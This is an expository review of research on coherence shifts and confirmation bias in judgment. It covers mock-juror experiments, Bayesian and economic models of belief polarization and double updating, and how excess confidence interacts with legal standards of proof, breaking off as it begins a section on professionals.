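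On the traditional view, a difficult choice widens the gap between how much people like the chosen and rejected items. The model's simulations also led to a new prediction, that the way this gap widens depends on how attractive the items are overall. Shultz, Léveillé and Lepper (1999) tested this in *Free choice and cognitive dissonance revisited* with 13-year-olds choosing between posters. When the children chose between posters they didn't much like, their opinion of the chosen one rose a great deal, as predicted. Chen and Risen's objection alone doesn't explain why the posters' overall appeal should matter in this way.

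If a constraint satisfaction network can produce the effects that made dissonance theory famous, part of the disagreement is about scope. Dissonance theory describes what happens when people's own actions embarrass them or commit them to something. Constraint satisfaction covers those cases and also a student trying to understand somebody else's lawsuit. The theories still conflict over whether people's judgments change before they commit, since nothing in a network would delay the changes until then.

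### Anger, sympathy and the evidence

Early studies of coherence shifts measured only "cold" cognitions, such as judgments about facts and the strength of analogies. Thagard had built a network called HOTCO ("hot coherence"), in which each option also has a unit for how desirable it is. In *The Coherence Effect*, Simon and colleagues tested whether people's feelings and wishes shift along with their judgments of the evidence.

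In Study 1, people read about a couple, Jenny and Mark, and judged whether Jenny was seriously committed to the relationship. The signs were mixed. For example, she had failed to turn up to dinner with Mark's parents but had taken him to an event for her immediate family. Most of the 178 people in the analysis thought she was not committed. People's readings of the individual incidents shifted toward whichever conclusion they reached.

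Participants' feelings matched their verdicts. On a seven-point scale, people who doubted Jenny's commitment averaged 3.02 for anger toward her, compared with 1.65 among the others. They also felt more sympathy for Mark (4.70 against 3.34) and were less keen for the couple to stay together. The groups did not differ in how afraid they were of Jenny, so the doubters were not simply in a worse mood. But a study like this can't show what influenced what, since someone might have disliked Jenny from the start and interpreted the incidents accordingly.

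Study 2 therefore varied one piece of evidence. The researchers analyzed answers from 538 people who acted as jurors in the trial of Jason Wells, accused of killing a security guard during a theft. For some, an eyewitness was "absolutely certain" that Wells was the man he had seen, while for others he was "not certain at all". The share of guilty verdicts was 34.6% with the uncertain witness and 60.9% with the certain one.

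The witness's certainty also changed how people read evidence that had nothing to do with him, such as Wells's alibi. A manager had seen Wells collecting his child from a swim meet about 40 minutes after the crime, and the drive usually took 45 minutes. People who had heard the certain witness agreed less with the two readings that favored Wells, including the claim that he could hardly have made the drive in time (an average of 0.19 across both, compared with 1.05). They agreed more with the two incriminating readings (0.18, compared with −0.66).

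These differences were small, and the witness's certainty explained only about 3% of the variation in either set of readings. But the researchers had assigned the witness at random, and the sample was several times larger than in the libel experiment that varied Smith's past. Jurors had no personal stake in how long an evening drive takes, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that requires a threat to the self. Some of the change could be ordinary inference, since anyone who is convinced that Wells did it and believes the manager has to conclude that Wells made the drive.

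The certain witness also made people angrier with Wells, less sympathetic to him and more eager to see him convicted. People are usually angry with someone they believe is a murderer, so it is more informative to test whether feelings can change how people read the evidence. In Studies 3 and 4, participants acted as a university administrator and decided whether a student, Debbie Miller, had cheated in an exam. In Study 3, some of them also read that a drunk driver had killed Debbie's teenage brother a few months earlier. The researchers chose sympathy rather than anger because making participants angry by telling them about something bad Debbie had done would also have given them a reason to suspect her. Study 4 gave participants a motive to favor one side. Both the sympathy and the motive changed participants' verdicts, their readings of the facts and their other feelings.

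The brother's death is poor evidence that Debbie did not cheat. If anything, grief might have made studying harder and cheating more tempting. So this result supports the idea that feelings belong to the same network as judgments of fact and can influence them in both directions. It doesn't show that dissonance is involved. Simon and colleagues distinguish everyday reactions to other people, such as anger and sympathy, from the unpleasant inner tension that Festinger had in mind, which they did not set out to study.

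### Before and after a decision

The timing evidence rules out Festinger's claim that people evaluate their options impartially until they commit themselves, at least in complicated cases like *Quest v. Smith*. A threat to the self can't be the general cause of coherence shifts either, since students showed these shifts while memorizing arguments about a company they had never heard of.

The older view could be rescued with an idea from 1962, when the dissonance researchers Jack Brehm and Arthur Cohen imagined taking "snapshots" of a person in conflict. Each change in preference between two snapshots could count as a small decision, so the usual principles of dissonance would apply from the beginning. This fits how people often decide. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* points out that a decision is not all-or-none and that one option usually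 emerges as the leader along the way. But if every passing preference is a decision, dissonance theory no longer predicts when shifts will start, and no measurement of their timing could count against it.

Dissonance may also shift people's ratings further after the verdict. In the second and third experiments from 2001, students who found for Smith moved their ratings reliably further toward their verdict after giving it, but students who found for Quest did not. Brownstein's bettors also became more optimistic after placing their bets. Either discomfort or a few more minutes of thinking could explain these late changes.

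Three theories besides constraint satisfaction would predict that ratings shift before a verdict. Henry Montgomery proposed in 1983 that people restructure a choice until one option clearly beats the others. Ola Svenson argued that they push the options apart before deciding and again afterwards to guard against regret. Judson Mills argued that they do so to feel certain before they commit. But constraint satisfaction more easily explains why ratings also shifted among people who were only memorizing the case, since they had no decision to prepare for.

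The largest gap in the evidence concerns the role of discomfort. Reading twelve conflicting arguments may well be unpleasant, but the 2001 experiments did not measure whether the students felt any tension or whether it eased as their ratings became more consistent. A method from dissonance research could help. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave people a harmless pill and told some of them it would make them tense. Those people could blame the pill for any discomfort, and they changed their attitudes much less than the others did. If the same pill and warning reduced coherence shifts in students who were still waiting to decide the Quest case, discomfort would be part of the cause even before a verdict.

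## When fitting evidence to a favored hypothesis is rational

People are sometimes right to let a conclusion affect how they judge the evidence. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend in Berkeley, California, who says a coyote walked past her house. Coyotes live in the nearby hills, so you believe her. If the same friend says she saw a polar bear, you assume she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. You are right to trust her less about the polar bear, even though your only reason is what you already believed about the local wildlife.

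People's belief in a hypothesis may lead them to revise their view of what a piece of evidence means or how reliable its source is. They may then count that revised view as new support for the same belief. Bayes' rule often requires the revision, but it never allows the second step, which counts the original belief twice.

### A witness who contradicts the juror

A juror thinks there is a 75% chance that the defendant is guilty. A witness then says "innocent". The juror thinks there is an even chance that this witness is reliable, meaning that he knows the truth and tells it. Otherwise he is equally likely to say "guilty" or "innocent", whatever happened. Out of 16 cases like this one, she should expect the following:

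| Situation | Cases | Cases in which the witness says "innocent" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilty, reliable witness | 6 | 0 |
| Guilty, unreliable witness | 6 | 3 |
| Innocent, reliable witness | 2 | 2 |
| Innocent, unreliable witness | 2 | 1 |

The witness says "innocent" in six cases. The defendant is guilty in three of them, so the juror should lower her probability of guilt to 50%. The witness is reliable in only two, so she should also lower her trust in him from 1/2 to 1/3. It is rational for her suspicion of the defendant to make her more suspicious of the witness.

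She makes a mistake if she first lowers her trust to 1/3 because the testimony clashes with her opinion, and only then works out how much weight to give the testimony. A witness with a 1/3 chance of being reliable is twice as likely to say "innocent" about an innocent person as about a guilty one, so her odds of guilt fall from 3:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. The extra 10 percentage points come from using the clash twice, once to discount the witness and again when she combines his testimony with her original odds. If he then testified about something else, she could properly start from a trust of 1/3.

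Another juror, who starts with a 25% estimate of guilt, hears the same witness. Her estimate should fall to 10%, and her trust in him should rise to 60%. The two jurors began with the same opinion of the witness and now disagree about him, although neither has made a mistake. But both estimates of guilt have fallen, and the gap between them has narrowed from 50 percentage points to 40.

### An illegible laboratory report

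Now suppose the first juror, still at 75%, receives a laboratory report instead. The test is right three times out of four, but someone has spilled coffee on the only copy and nobody can read the result. The spill had nothing to do with what the report said, so the ruined page is equally likely whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The juror should stay at 75%.

She can still make a reasonable guess about the result. Given her opinion of the defendant, there is a 62.5% chance that the report incriminated him. Her estimate would rise to 90% if she knew that it did, and fall to 50% if she knew that it cleared him. The average of these estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, is 75%, so guessing does no harm as long as she keeps both possibilities in mind.

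If she settles on the likelier result and treats it as if she had read it, she gives the page a likelihood ratio of 3 and ends up at 90%. A second illegible report, treated the same way, takes her to 96%. A juror who starts at 25% and makes the same mistake drops to 10% and then to 4%. The two are now more than 90 percentage points apart, though they have learned nothing about the case.

### Remembering the interpretation and forgetting the doubt

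Economists have modeled both kinds of misreading, mistaking a clear signal for its opposite and deciding too soon what an unclear one means. In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) model people who sometimes misread a signal that contradicts their current belief as support for it, then apply Bayes' rule to what they think they saw. They show that these people become overconfident, and that the hypothesis they favor may even be more likely to be wrong than right.

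Suppose, for example, that a juror starts at even odds and misreads half of the items that go against her leaning as supporting it. Each item is twice as likely to point to the true verdict as to the false one. She registers three incriminating items and then two exculpatory ones, so by her own count the odds of guilt are 2 to 1, or 67%. But she was leaning toward guilt from the first item onward, so she may have misread the second and third items, while the two she registered as exculpatory must be genuine. Someone who knew about her habit would put the probability of guilt at about 44%.

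Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) object in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* that this model does not explain why people misread signals. In their own model, people understand clear signals correctly but interpret each ambiguous one to fit whichever hypothesis they currently think more likely. They then remember the interpretation and forget that the signal was ambiguous. Fryer and colleagues call this "double updating".

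In a trial version of their main example, jurors receive 12 reports. Three point to guilt, two point to innocence, five are ambiguous and two contain no information. A clear report is right two times out of three. Jurors who ignore the ambiguous reports should move from a 75% probability of guilt to 86%, or from 25% to 40%. Jurors who interpret them according to their current leaning end up above 99% if they started at 75%, and at 2% if they started at 25%. With clear reports this accurate, lasting disagreement becomes possible once more than a quarter of the informative reports are ambiguous.

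In another version of the model, signals can take any value, and people pull each one toward their current opinion before they learn from it. If their first opinion was about as precise as a single signal, it still makes up half of their final opinion, however many signals they see. Under Bayes' rule, its share would shrink toward zero as signals accumulated.

Fryer and colleagues also offer a partial defense of this behavior. Someone who has to act immediately on each ambiguous signal does best to assume it fits the likelier hypothesis. The harm comes from storing that guess as evidence. People who can't remember which signals were ambiguous but care about the long run would do better to interpret such signals at random for a while and follow their beliefs only later. They would make more mistakes at first but be much less likely to settle on the wrong hypothesis.

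In an online test of the model, 608 people read six summaries of real research on whether the death penalty deters murder and six on whether humans cause climate change. Their prior opinions slightly affected how they read the summaries. When two people's opinions were 10 points apart on a scale from −8 to 8, their ratings of the same summary differed by 0.5 to 1.3 points on average. Both Bayes' rule and double updating can explain this difference, so the more important question is how people's opinions changed.

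The paper reports that 55.1% of participants polarized, meaning they moved further from the average opinion, on at least one of the two topics. On each topic separately, 32.9% did. If polarizing on one topic were unrelated to polarizing on the other, 55% would polarize on at least one, so there is no sign that some people are especially prone to it. Some would also move away from the average simply because they answered a little differently the second time. The overall spread of opinions increased on climate change but not reliably on the death penalty.

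*Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation* found that participants rated several arguments on political topics differently depending on what they already believed, but their opinions did not polarize after reading them. People can evidently judge an argument in light of their beliefs without becoming more extreme, so ratings that look biased are not enough to show double counting.

### When two people should move further apart

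In the best-known study of belief polarization (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two fictional studies with conflicting results on whether it deters crime. Both groups became more confident that they had been right. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that Bayes' rule sometimes requires this kind of polarization, which psychologists had long treated as plainly irrational.

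In one example, two spectators, Alice and Bob, glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger. They agree about the position on the board, but which player it favors depends on who is playing white, and they disagree about that.

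Jern and colleagues worked out when this can happen. They considered two people who agree on how, and how strongly, the relevant facts are connected, but start with different beliefs about some of them. If those beliefs affect what evidence they should expect only through the hypothesis, both people must revise their belief in the hypothesis in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if another disputed fact also affects what evidence they should expect, as the color of Smith's pieces does.

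For the death penalty study, the further fact might be what most experts believe. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. In one of the models, a study gets the right answer 90% of the time if the experts are right. If they are wrong, their bias makes it right only half the time. Two studies will then conflict 18% of the time if the experts are right, and 50% of the time if they are wrong. Conflicting results are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong, which supports Alice's view and raises her confidence in deterrence to 88%. Bob, who holds the opposite opinions, becomes 88% sure that there is no deterrent effect, and neither of them has counted any evidence twice.

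Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't rule out that participants thought this way. One result fits the model poorly. When supporters read the favorable study first, the unfavorable one that followed made them slightly more confident, though the model predicts it should have made them less confident. But the 1979 paper did not report how much the answers varied, so this could have been chance. In simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, opinions diverged in 5% to 12% of cases, even though the researchers used only networks in which divergence was possible. This shows that rational polarization does not require carefully chosen probabilities, but it does not show how often it happens in real life.

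No experiment can rule out Bayesian reasoning altogether, because a critic can always suppose that participants had some further belief that makes their answers rational. Fryer and colleagues acknowledge this about their own experiment. They think double updating explains their data more directly but call that judgment subjective. The two explanations do differ in the long run, because fully rational people should eventually agree if they see enough varied evidence, whereas people who store their interpretations can grow further apart forever.

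### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly asks whether people are justified in scrutinizing evidence more closely when they dislike its conclusion. He starts with a puzzle from Saul Kripke. If you know something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, so it may seem sensible to ignore such evidence. Kelly adopts Gilbert Harman's solution. New counterevidence may make your belief unjustified, and then you can't use it to dismiss that evidence.

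Kelly thinks most people instead pay more attention to evidence against their views. Participants in polarization experiments do this, and the flaws they find are often real. Kelly imagines Socrates giving an argument for immortal souls to Cebes, who is sure that humans don't have them. If Cebes rejects the argument merely because he dislikes its conclusion, he is being dogmatic. But if his disbelief makes him look harder and he finds a real equivocation, that flaw is a good reason to reject the argument, just as it would be if a believer in immortal souls had found it.

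People also look harder for other explanations of unwelcome facts. If a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbor, a supporter may accept deterrence as the explanation, while an opponent is more likely to look for another. Kelly argues that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which plausible rival explanations a person knows about. Once the opponent has thought of a good one, she should treat the murder rates as weaker evidence for deterrence than the supporter does.

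The earlier witness example shows how selective checking can make honest people disagree more. Suppose there are two such witnesses, one saying "guilty" and the other "innocent", so that their testimony cancels out. The juror at 75% investigates only the witness who disagrees with her and finds that he was guessing. She should ignore him and move to 90%. The juror at 25% investigates only the other witness, finds that he was guessing too, and should move to 10%. Both have reasoned correctly from what they found, and if they shared their findings, they would return to 75% and 25%.

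The first juror's investigation could have hurt her side, since there was a one in six chance that it would show the witness to be reliable and so prove the defendant innocent. Before she checked, the average of her possible later estimates was still 75%. She would be making a mistake only if she treated the witness she never checked as certainly reliable because she had found nothing wrong with him.

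This defense covers what people should believe given the evidence they have found, which Kelly separates from whether they should have searched so unevenly. How long to spend on an argument depends partly on practical matters, such as whether you have a plane to catch. Fryer and colleagues also found a pattern that doesn't fit his account well. In their experiment, people's prior opinions affected how they read summaries that agreed with them but had little reliable effect on how they read summaries that disagreed. They warn that their sample may have been too small to examine this properly.

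### Predicting your own change of mind

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst makes the bolder claim that people can sometimes rationally predict which way their own opinions will move. They can do so only when the evidence is ambiguous, by which he means that the rational response to it is not obvious.

His main example is mental search, such as looking for a flaw in an argument. If you find one, you know it is there, but if you don't, you may be unsure whether the argument is sound or you missed something. Suppose a juror thinks there is an even chance that an alibi has a flaw, and that she would spot half of all flaws. She then has a 25% chance of finding one. If she finds nothing, by Bayes' rule she should lower her estimate of the chance of a flaw to 33%, which keeps her average estimate across the two outcomes at 50%. If she is unsure what her failure means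 and lowers it only to 40%, the average rises to 55%, and she could have predicted that rise before she began.

Dorst argues that a predictable rise like this can be rational if the person can also expect the search to make her opinions more accurate. He proves that, under this standard, predictable polarization can be rational only when the evidence is ambiguous. He also reports experimental evidence that mental search polarizes opinions, and simulations in which it produces confirmation bias.

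*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the usual rule that the probability you give a claim today must equal the probability you expect, on average, to give it tomorrow. A related objection is that if you expect that tomorrow you would, on average, be happy to sell a contract for 48 cents, you have no reason to refuse that price today. Dorst can reply that the usual rule assumes people always know what their evidence supports, which he denies. The dispute is therefore about how to model people who are unsure of their own reasoning.

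Even if Dorst is right, his argument excuses only some coherence shifts. Searching for flaws can improve accuracy because people sometimes find them. Treating an illegible laboratory report as incriminating can't make anyone more accurate, and it is hard to see what in a neutral passage about a beach resort could justify a student's reading it as support for her favorite.

### Which shifts in the experiments could be rational

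Whether a coherence shift is an error depends largely on what the researchers asked. In the libel experiments, students rated how much they agreed with various claims. This agreement should reflect everything they know, so it can reasonably change as the rest of the case becomes clearer. A juror who starts out 90% sure of guilt and hears the witness say "innocent" should end at 75%, and her trust in him should fall from 1/2 to 1/6. The juror who starts at 25% should come to trust him more. Their ratings of the witness before and after the testimony would show a coherence shift in both jurors, although neither has made an error.

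In Russo's step-by-step method, participants judge which option each new item of evidence favors. This is closer to estimating the item's likelihood ratio, so a tilt toward the leading option is harder to defend as rational.

Several shifts could be sensible inferences about sources. When three weather services disagree with a fourth, the fourth is probably less reliable than it seemed, so students had good reason to trust it less. Smith's record of libel was a reason to doubt his account of the facts. People who were already convinced that Wells was guilty could also sensibly infer that he had made the drive to the swim meet. This would be a mistake only if they counted that inference as further evidence of his guilt, which the experiments did not measure.

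Other shifts are much harder to defend. The quiz question about two unnamed cities gave students no reason to lose confidence that state capitals tend to be large. People also saw identical descriptions of renovated interiors as favoring the apartment they already preferred. If good qualities tend to go together, it is reasonable to guess that an apartment with a good location may also have the better renovation. But that guess can't add to the case for choosing the apartment, because it rests entirely on what people already knew about it.

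The points in the libel case are logically unrelated, and no obvious fact connects them in the way Jern and colleagues require. A general sympathy for companies might have connected them, but the students' early answers showed little sign of it. The evidence is strongest when researchers randomly assign something irrelevant, such as a side to argue for or a reason to feel sorry for the accused.

The distorted memories may have been sensible guesses, but people who forget how an item first looked to them can't correct for double counting. The model by Fryer and colleagues includes similar forgetting, although it assumes people forget that a signal was ambiguous, not what they first thought of it.

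Ratings of separate items can't show how much people double count, because the error lies in how they combine the items. A more direct test would be to give people problems with known probabilities, like the one about the witness, and then ask them how likely guilt is. Answers around 50% would show that people had discounted the witness correctly, and answers around 60% would suggest that they had discounted him twice.

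## Excess confidence and the standard of proof

People who count a leaning twice end up more confident than their evidence warrants. If that confidence also leads them to read the next item as more favorable to the side they lean toward, the error can grow with every item, even when no item favors either side.

Suppose a juror thinks there is a 60% chance that the defendant is guilty, or odds of 1.5 to 1. She then hears five neutral pieces of evidence, each with a true likelihood ratio of 1, so she should stay at 60%. Instead she treats each one as evidence of guilt, and she gives it more weight the surer she already is. In this invented example, the likelihood ratio she assigns to each item is the square root of her current odds.

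| Item | Probability of guilt before | Ratio she gives the item | Probability of guilt after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 1.22 | 65% |
| 2 | 65% | 1.36 | 71% |
| 3 | 71% | 1.58 | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.98 | 89% |
| 5 | 89% | 2.79 | 96% |

If she had misread every item as much as she misread the first, she would have reached about 81%. The rest of the increase comes from the feedback loop between her confidence and her readings. A juror who started at 40% and made the same mistake would end at 4%.

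For such a loop to exist, confidence has to affect how people interpret new information, and those interpretations have to affect their confidence. Researchers have repeatedly found that people distort new information more when they are more confident in the leading option. They have paid less attention to how distortion affects confidence. In studies from 2009 and 2011, Michael DeKay's group found that the more people distorted an item toward the leading option, the more strongly they preferred that option afterward.

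### Entrepreneurs and an oat bran advertisement

In 2025 Boyle, Russo and Kim followed the loop as entrepreneurs decided whether to recommend launching a hypothetical business. The entrepreneurs read several pieces of information that were neutral overall. After each one, they judged whether it supported a launch and said how confident they were that they would choose to launch. How they read a new item depended on how confident they already were, and the more they distorted it, the more confident they became. This happened whether they leaned toward launching or against it.

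Entrepreneurs usually want to launch, so many of them probably had a favorite before they read anything. A follow-up study gave 142 students from American MBA programs a decision where a preference was more likely to develop as they read. The students played a marketing executive deciding whether to run an advertisement claiming that an oat bran cereal lowers cholesterol. After an introduction, they read four passages, each with reasons for and against running it. In one, the target customers care a great deal about health, but a medical review has found no conclusive evidence that oat bran lowers cholesterol.

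To make the passages roughly neutral, the researchers tested them on more than 500 other people and rewrote them until the average ratings were within one point of the middle of a nine-point scale.

The MBA students rated how far each passage favored the advertisement. They also gave their certainty that they would run it, from 0% to 100%, once after the introduction and once after every passage. The researchers summarized each student's five certainty ratings, *c*₀ to *c*₄, in one number:

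*confidence trend = −2c₀ − c₁ + c₃ + 2c₄*

A positive trend means that the student moved toward running the advertisement. The researchers calculated a similar trend for the four passage ratings. The two trends correlated at 0.28, so students whose ratings moved toward one option also tended to become more certain of that option. The ratings trend accounted for about 8% of the variation in the confidence trend.

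This correlation fits the loop, but it could also appear without any distortion. A student who thinks the later passages favor the advertisement should become more certain about running it. The loop differs in predicting that certainty also affects later ratings, and here the evidence for that was weak. Students' average certainty correlated only 0.13 with the trend in their ratings, which just missed the usual threshold for significance even in a lenient one-sided test (p = 0.057). Stronger evidence for this link comes from experiments such as DeKay's with gambles, where the researchers chose at random which option took the early lead.

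The passages also shared an ethical theme, so someone who hates misleading advertisements could honestly read all four as reasons not to run this one. Every student read the passages in the same order, which may have caused some of the changes in confidence. The decision was also hypothetical, and people might distort the evidence less or more if a real campaign depended on it.

The researchers argue that the same balanced information can't justify some students becoming surer that they should run the advertisement and others becoming surer that they should not. That is a reasonable argument about the group, but it doesn't show how much of any one student's confidence was unjustified. The researchers did not set a level above which confidence would count as excessive.

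Students did not seem to know when this was happening to them. The researchers asked 53 of them how biased they had been, and their answers had almost no correlation (−0.005) with the size of their confidence trends. Two personality measures, enjoyment of thinking and tolerance for ambiguity, also did not predict who would have a large trend. With so few students, the true correlation between reported bias and trend size could still be as large as about 0.27 in either direction.

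The trend is also an imperfect measure of rising confidence. A student whose certainty of running the advertisement falls steadily from 50% to 10% gets a score of −100. So does a student who falls from 90% to 50%, even though she has gone from nearly certain to undecided. The researchers ignored the sign when they compared trends with self-reported bias, which counts both students as having become more confident. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether people can notice their own growing overconfidence.

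### Conviction as a legal test

Extra confidence may do a shopper little harm. Russo, Carlson and Meloy pointed out in 2006 that people who distort information in favor of a product they would have bought anyway become more confident without making a less accurate choice. But extra confidence can change a juror's verdict, which depends on how sure she is.

The standard of proof is the degree of certainty a fact-finder must reach before deciding against a party. Courts in the United States use three standards. In most civil cases, the plaintiff needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. Some especially serious civil cases require "clear and convincing evidence", and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

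Lawyers disagree about whether such standards refer to a probability or a state of mind. *Preponderance of the Evidence versus Intime Conviction* (Engel, 2008) compares the American standards with those of continental Europe, where judges generally have to be personally convinced, even in civil cases. The French code of criminal procedure reduces their task to one question, "Are you personally convinced?" Germany's highest civil court has held that even a very high probability is not enough if the judge has not overcome her doubts.

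American criminal courts often describe proof similarly. In 1850 a Massachusetts court wrote of "an abiding conviction, to a moral certainty". The notes to Pennsylvania's model jury instructions compare reaching the standard to warming a room to 75 degrees, where nobody can point to the 75th degree but people can sense when the room is that warm.

In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon argued that legal doctrine rests on mistaken ideas about how people think, and that this leads to systematic errors at trial. He reasoned that jurors often face weak, conflicting or incomplete evidence, and that coherence shifts make such a case look more one-sided as they decide, so they end up more certain than they were at the start. If the standard of proof depends on how certain jurors feel, a weak case can meet it because the process of deciding has made them more certain.

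The 1999 libel study supports much of this. Most of the students were highly confident about a case that had split them almost evenly, and their confidence rose during the decision without any new evidence.

Glöckner and Engel explain in *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* (2013) that Simon saw a related problem in appeals. When a jury has heard inadmissible evidence, such as an unlawfully obtained confession, an appeal court may uphold the conviction because the remaining evidence was sufficient. But the confession may have changed how the jurors judged that remaining evidence. For example, they might have thought an alibi witness was lying when they would otherwise have believed the testimony.

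Engel offers a partial defense of asking judges for their personal conviction. People tend to feel uneasy when they know they are taking a serious risk, and this unease can make them more careful. Asking a judge whether she is personally convinced reminds her that she is responsible for someone else's life, so it might have the same effect. Engel acknowledges that nobody had tested whether the feeling of confidence works this way. The experiment with auditors and salespeople gives the general idea only limited support, since accountability helped only the salespeople.

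### A simulation of wrongful convictions

If jurors' confidence does reinforce itself, a high standard of proof would make most of the resulting errors wrongful convictions. The law professor Dan Kahan illustrated this in a 2016 blog post for the Cultural Cognition Project, *Modeling the incoherence of coherence based reasoning*.

Each simulated case has eight independent pieces of evidence. Four favor the prosecution, with likelihood ratios drawn at random between 1.05 and 20, and four favor the defense to a similar degree. An unbiased juror multiplies the ratios together. A biased juror gives too much weight to evidence for the side she favors, and more so as her odds become more lopsided. At odds of 10 to 1 she counts such evidence at about twice its proper strength. (Kahan also describes the rule as adding one deciban, a factor of about 1.26, for each unit of odds. That would make the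 exaggeration at 10 to 1 about eightfold, so his two descriptions don't agree.)

Kahan ran 1,000 sets of 100 cases. Biased jurors saw far fewer cases as close than unbiased jurors did. He assumed that a conviction requires a 95% probability of guilt and counted a verdict as wrong if unbiased reasoning would have led to the opposite one. Wrong convictions far outnumbered wrong acquittals.

Suppose the evidence supports a 60% probability of guilt, which is too low to convict. If a juror's bias pushes her estimate down to 4%, she still acquits, so her excess confidence doesn't change the verdict. If it pushes her estimate up to 96%, she wrongly convicts. In a civil case that requires only a preponderance of the evidence, errors would be equally common in favor of either side.

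Kahan says he made up the numbers for illustration, and nobody can know the right ones without a lot of guesswork. The simulation therefore can't show how often juries convict people on weak evidence. It also assumes that jurors compare their estimate of guilt with a fixed number, but experiments with mock jurors suggest they don't.

### Changing the instructions and changing the odds

A stricter standard might fail to protect defendants if jurors responded to it with larger shifts. A juror who needs to be very sure might keep reinterpreting the evidence until she is. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a later survey of experiments, describes a similar process, in which people reason back and forth until their interpretation meets the standard. Taken literally, this description would make the choice of standard almost irrelevant.

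Glöckner and Engel tested this possibility by giving mock jurors American model jury instructions on either preponderance of the evidence or reasonable doubt. The stricter instruction reduced convictions, as it should, and larger coherence shifts did not cancel out its effect. This agrees with the earlier study in which Simon, Snow and Read changed the standard of proof and found the same pattern of shifts.

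Other experiments have found that instructions affect verdicts. *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts* describes an experiment in which 16% of mock jurors convicted after a proper instruction on reasonable doubt, compared with 29% of those who were also told "not to search for doubt" but "to search for the truth". A second study also found significantly more convictions with the added words. If jurors could always become as sure as the instructions required, the wording would not affect their verdicts so much.

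Jurors are much worse at turning a standard into a number. In an earlier, three-experiment version of their paper, Engel and Glöckner (2008) report that the minimum probabilities participants stated for a conviction differed too little between the two standards. When other researchers asked what probability of guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt" requires, some judges and mock jurors answered 90% or more, but others answered much lower. One person's interpretation may range from about 50% to over 90%.

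Glöckner and Engel also varied the strength of the evidence by changing only the probabilities they gave participants. An eyewitness who is 99% sure should count for more than one who is 80% sure, but people may remember only that there was an eyewitness. Even very large changes in the stated probabilities did not affect the conviction rate.

Suppose that 40% of jurors convict when the stated probabilities imply a 95% chance of guilt, and 40% also convict when they imply a 70% chance. A stricter instruction might reduce both rates to 25%, but a quarter of jurors would still convict despite a 30% chance of innocence.

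This result supports Simon's worry that people can be convinced by weak evidence, but it doesn't show that coherence shifts are the reason. People find isolated probabilities hard to judge, and may ignore them because they don't know whether 80% is high or low for an eyewitness. Glöckner and Engel recommend both making such numbers easier to evaluate and reducing the harmful effects of coherence-based reasoning.

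Jurors do respond to some kinds of evidence. In the trial of Jason Wells, they returned far more guilty verdicts when the eyewitness was certain than when the eyewitness was not. People seem to respond much more to a vivid difference in words than to a difference in numbers.

In the 2008 version, participants also convicted less often than the stated probabilities justified, under both standards. This complicates the argument, because one might expect too many convictions if shifts regularly carried weak cases over the threshold. But shifts can also strengthen a leaning toward innocence, and some participants may have demanded more certainty than the instructions required. The total number of convictions doesn't show whether the people who convicted had good enough evidence.

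### Hans and the missing money

One way to check is to compare people's confidence in a defendant's guilt with the confidence their own assessments of the evidence imply. An experiment at the University of Erfurt in Germany did this with a version of the Wells case in which nobody dies. Hans, an employee of a construction company, is one of eight people with access to a safe from which €5,200 has disappeared. A technician saw him leave the office around the time of the theft, and a camera filmed a car of the same rare model as his driving away. The next day he repaid a loan of €4,870. He says the money came from his sister-in-law, but he has no receipt. Another witness saw him at a school event across town 43 minutes after the car left, and the drive takes about 40 minutes.

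Of the 98 students in the analysis, 61 found Hans guilty. These 61 put the probability of his guilt at 80.4% on average, while those who acquitted him put it at 45.0%. Some gap is inevitable, since people who think a defendant is probably guilty are more likely to convict him.

The students then considered each piece of evidence separately. For example, they estimated how likely the technician would be to say he saw Hans leave the office if Hans had left, and if he had not. A computer combined each student's answers according to probability theory, using a diagram of which facts directly affect which others. On average, the calculated probability of guilt was lower than the students had first stated among those who had convicted Hans, and higher among those who had acquitted him.

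By their own assessments, many of the students who convicted Hans had been too sure. But part of this change could have the same cause as the apparent change in preference between two equally rated posters. Students who happened to state too high a probability were more likely to convict, and a second, equally imprecise estimate would tend to be lower. The students also answered the separate questions after giving their verdicts, so they may have already shifted their views of the evidence. That would have widened the gap between the two groups' calculated probabilities and hidden some of the overconfidence.

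### A threshold that works and still fails

Mock jurors convict less often when given a stricter instruction, so coherence shifts do not make standards of proof meaningless, at least for them. But a more modest version of Simon's argument still stands. Jurors can reach even a strict threshold on too little evidence, because some of their certainty comes from the process of deciding. How often this happens in real trials is unknown.

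A higher threshold helps most when jurors are clearly more confident in strong cases than in weak ones. Coherence shifts reduce this difference because they can make people nearly certain even when the evidence is weak. The juror at the start of this section should have stayed at 60% throughout. If she thinks proof beyond reasonable doubt requires 95% confidence, she will acquit after four neutral pieces of evidence, when she is at 89%, but convict after a fifth.

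## Judges, lawyers, physicians and other professionals

Most of the mock jurors in these experiments are students or volunteers who decide only one case. Judges, lawyers and physicians regularly weigh conflicting evidence, and their training encourages them to consider more than one explanation, which could protect them from coherence shifts. But their work could also make the shifts worse, because lawyers start out on one side, and judges and physicians often have to act on a provisional view before they have all the evidence.

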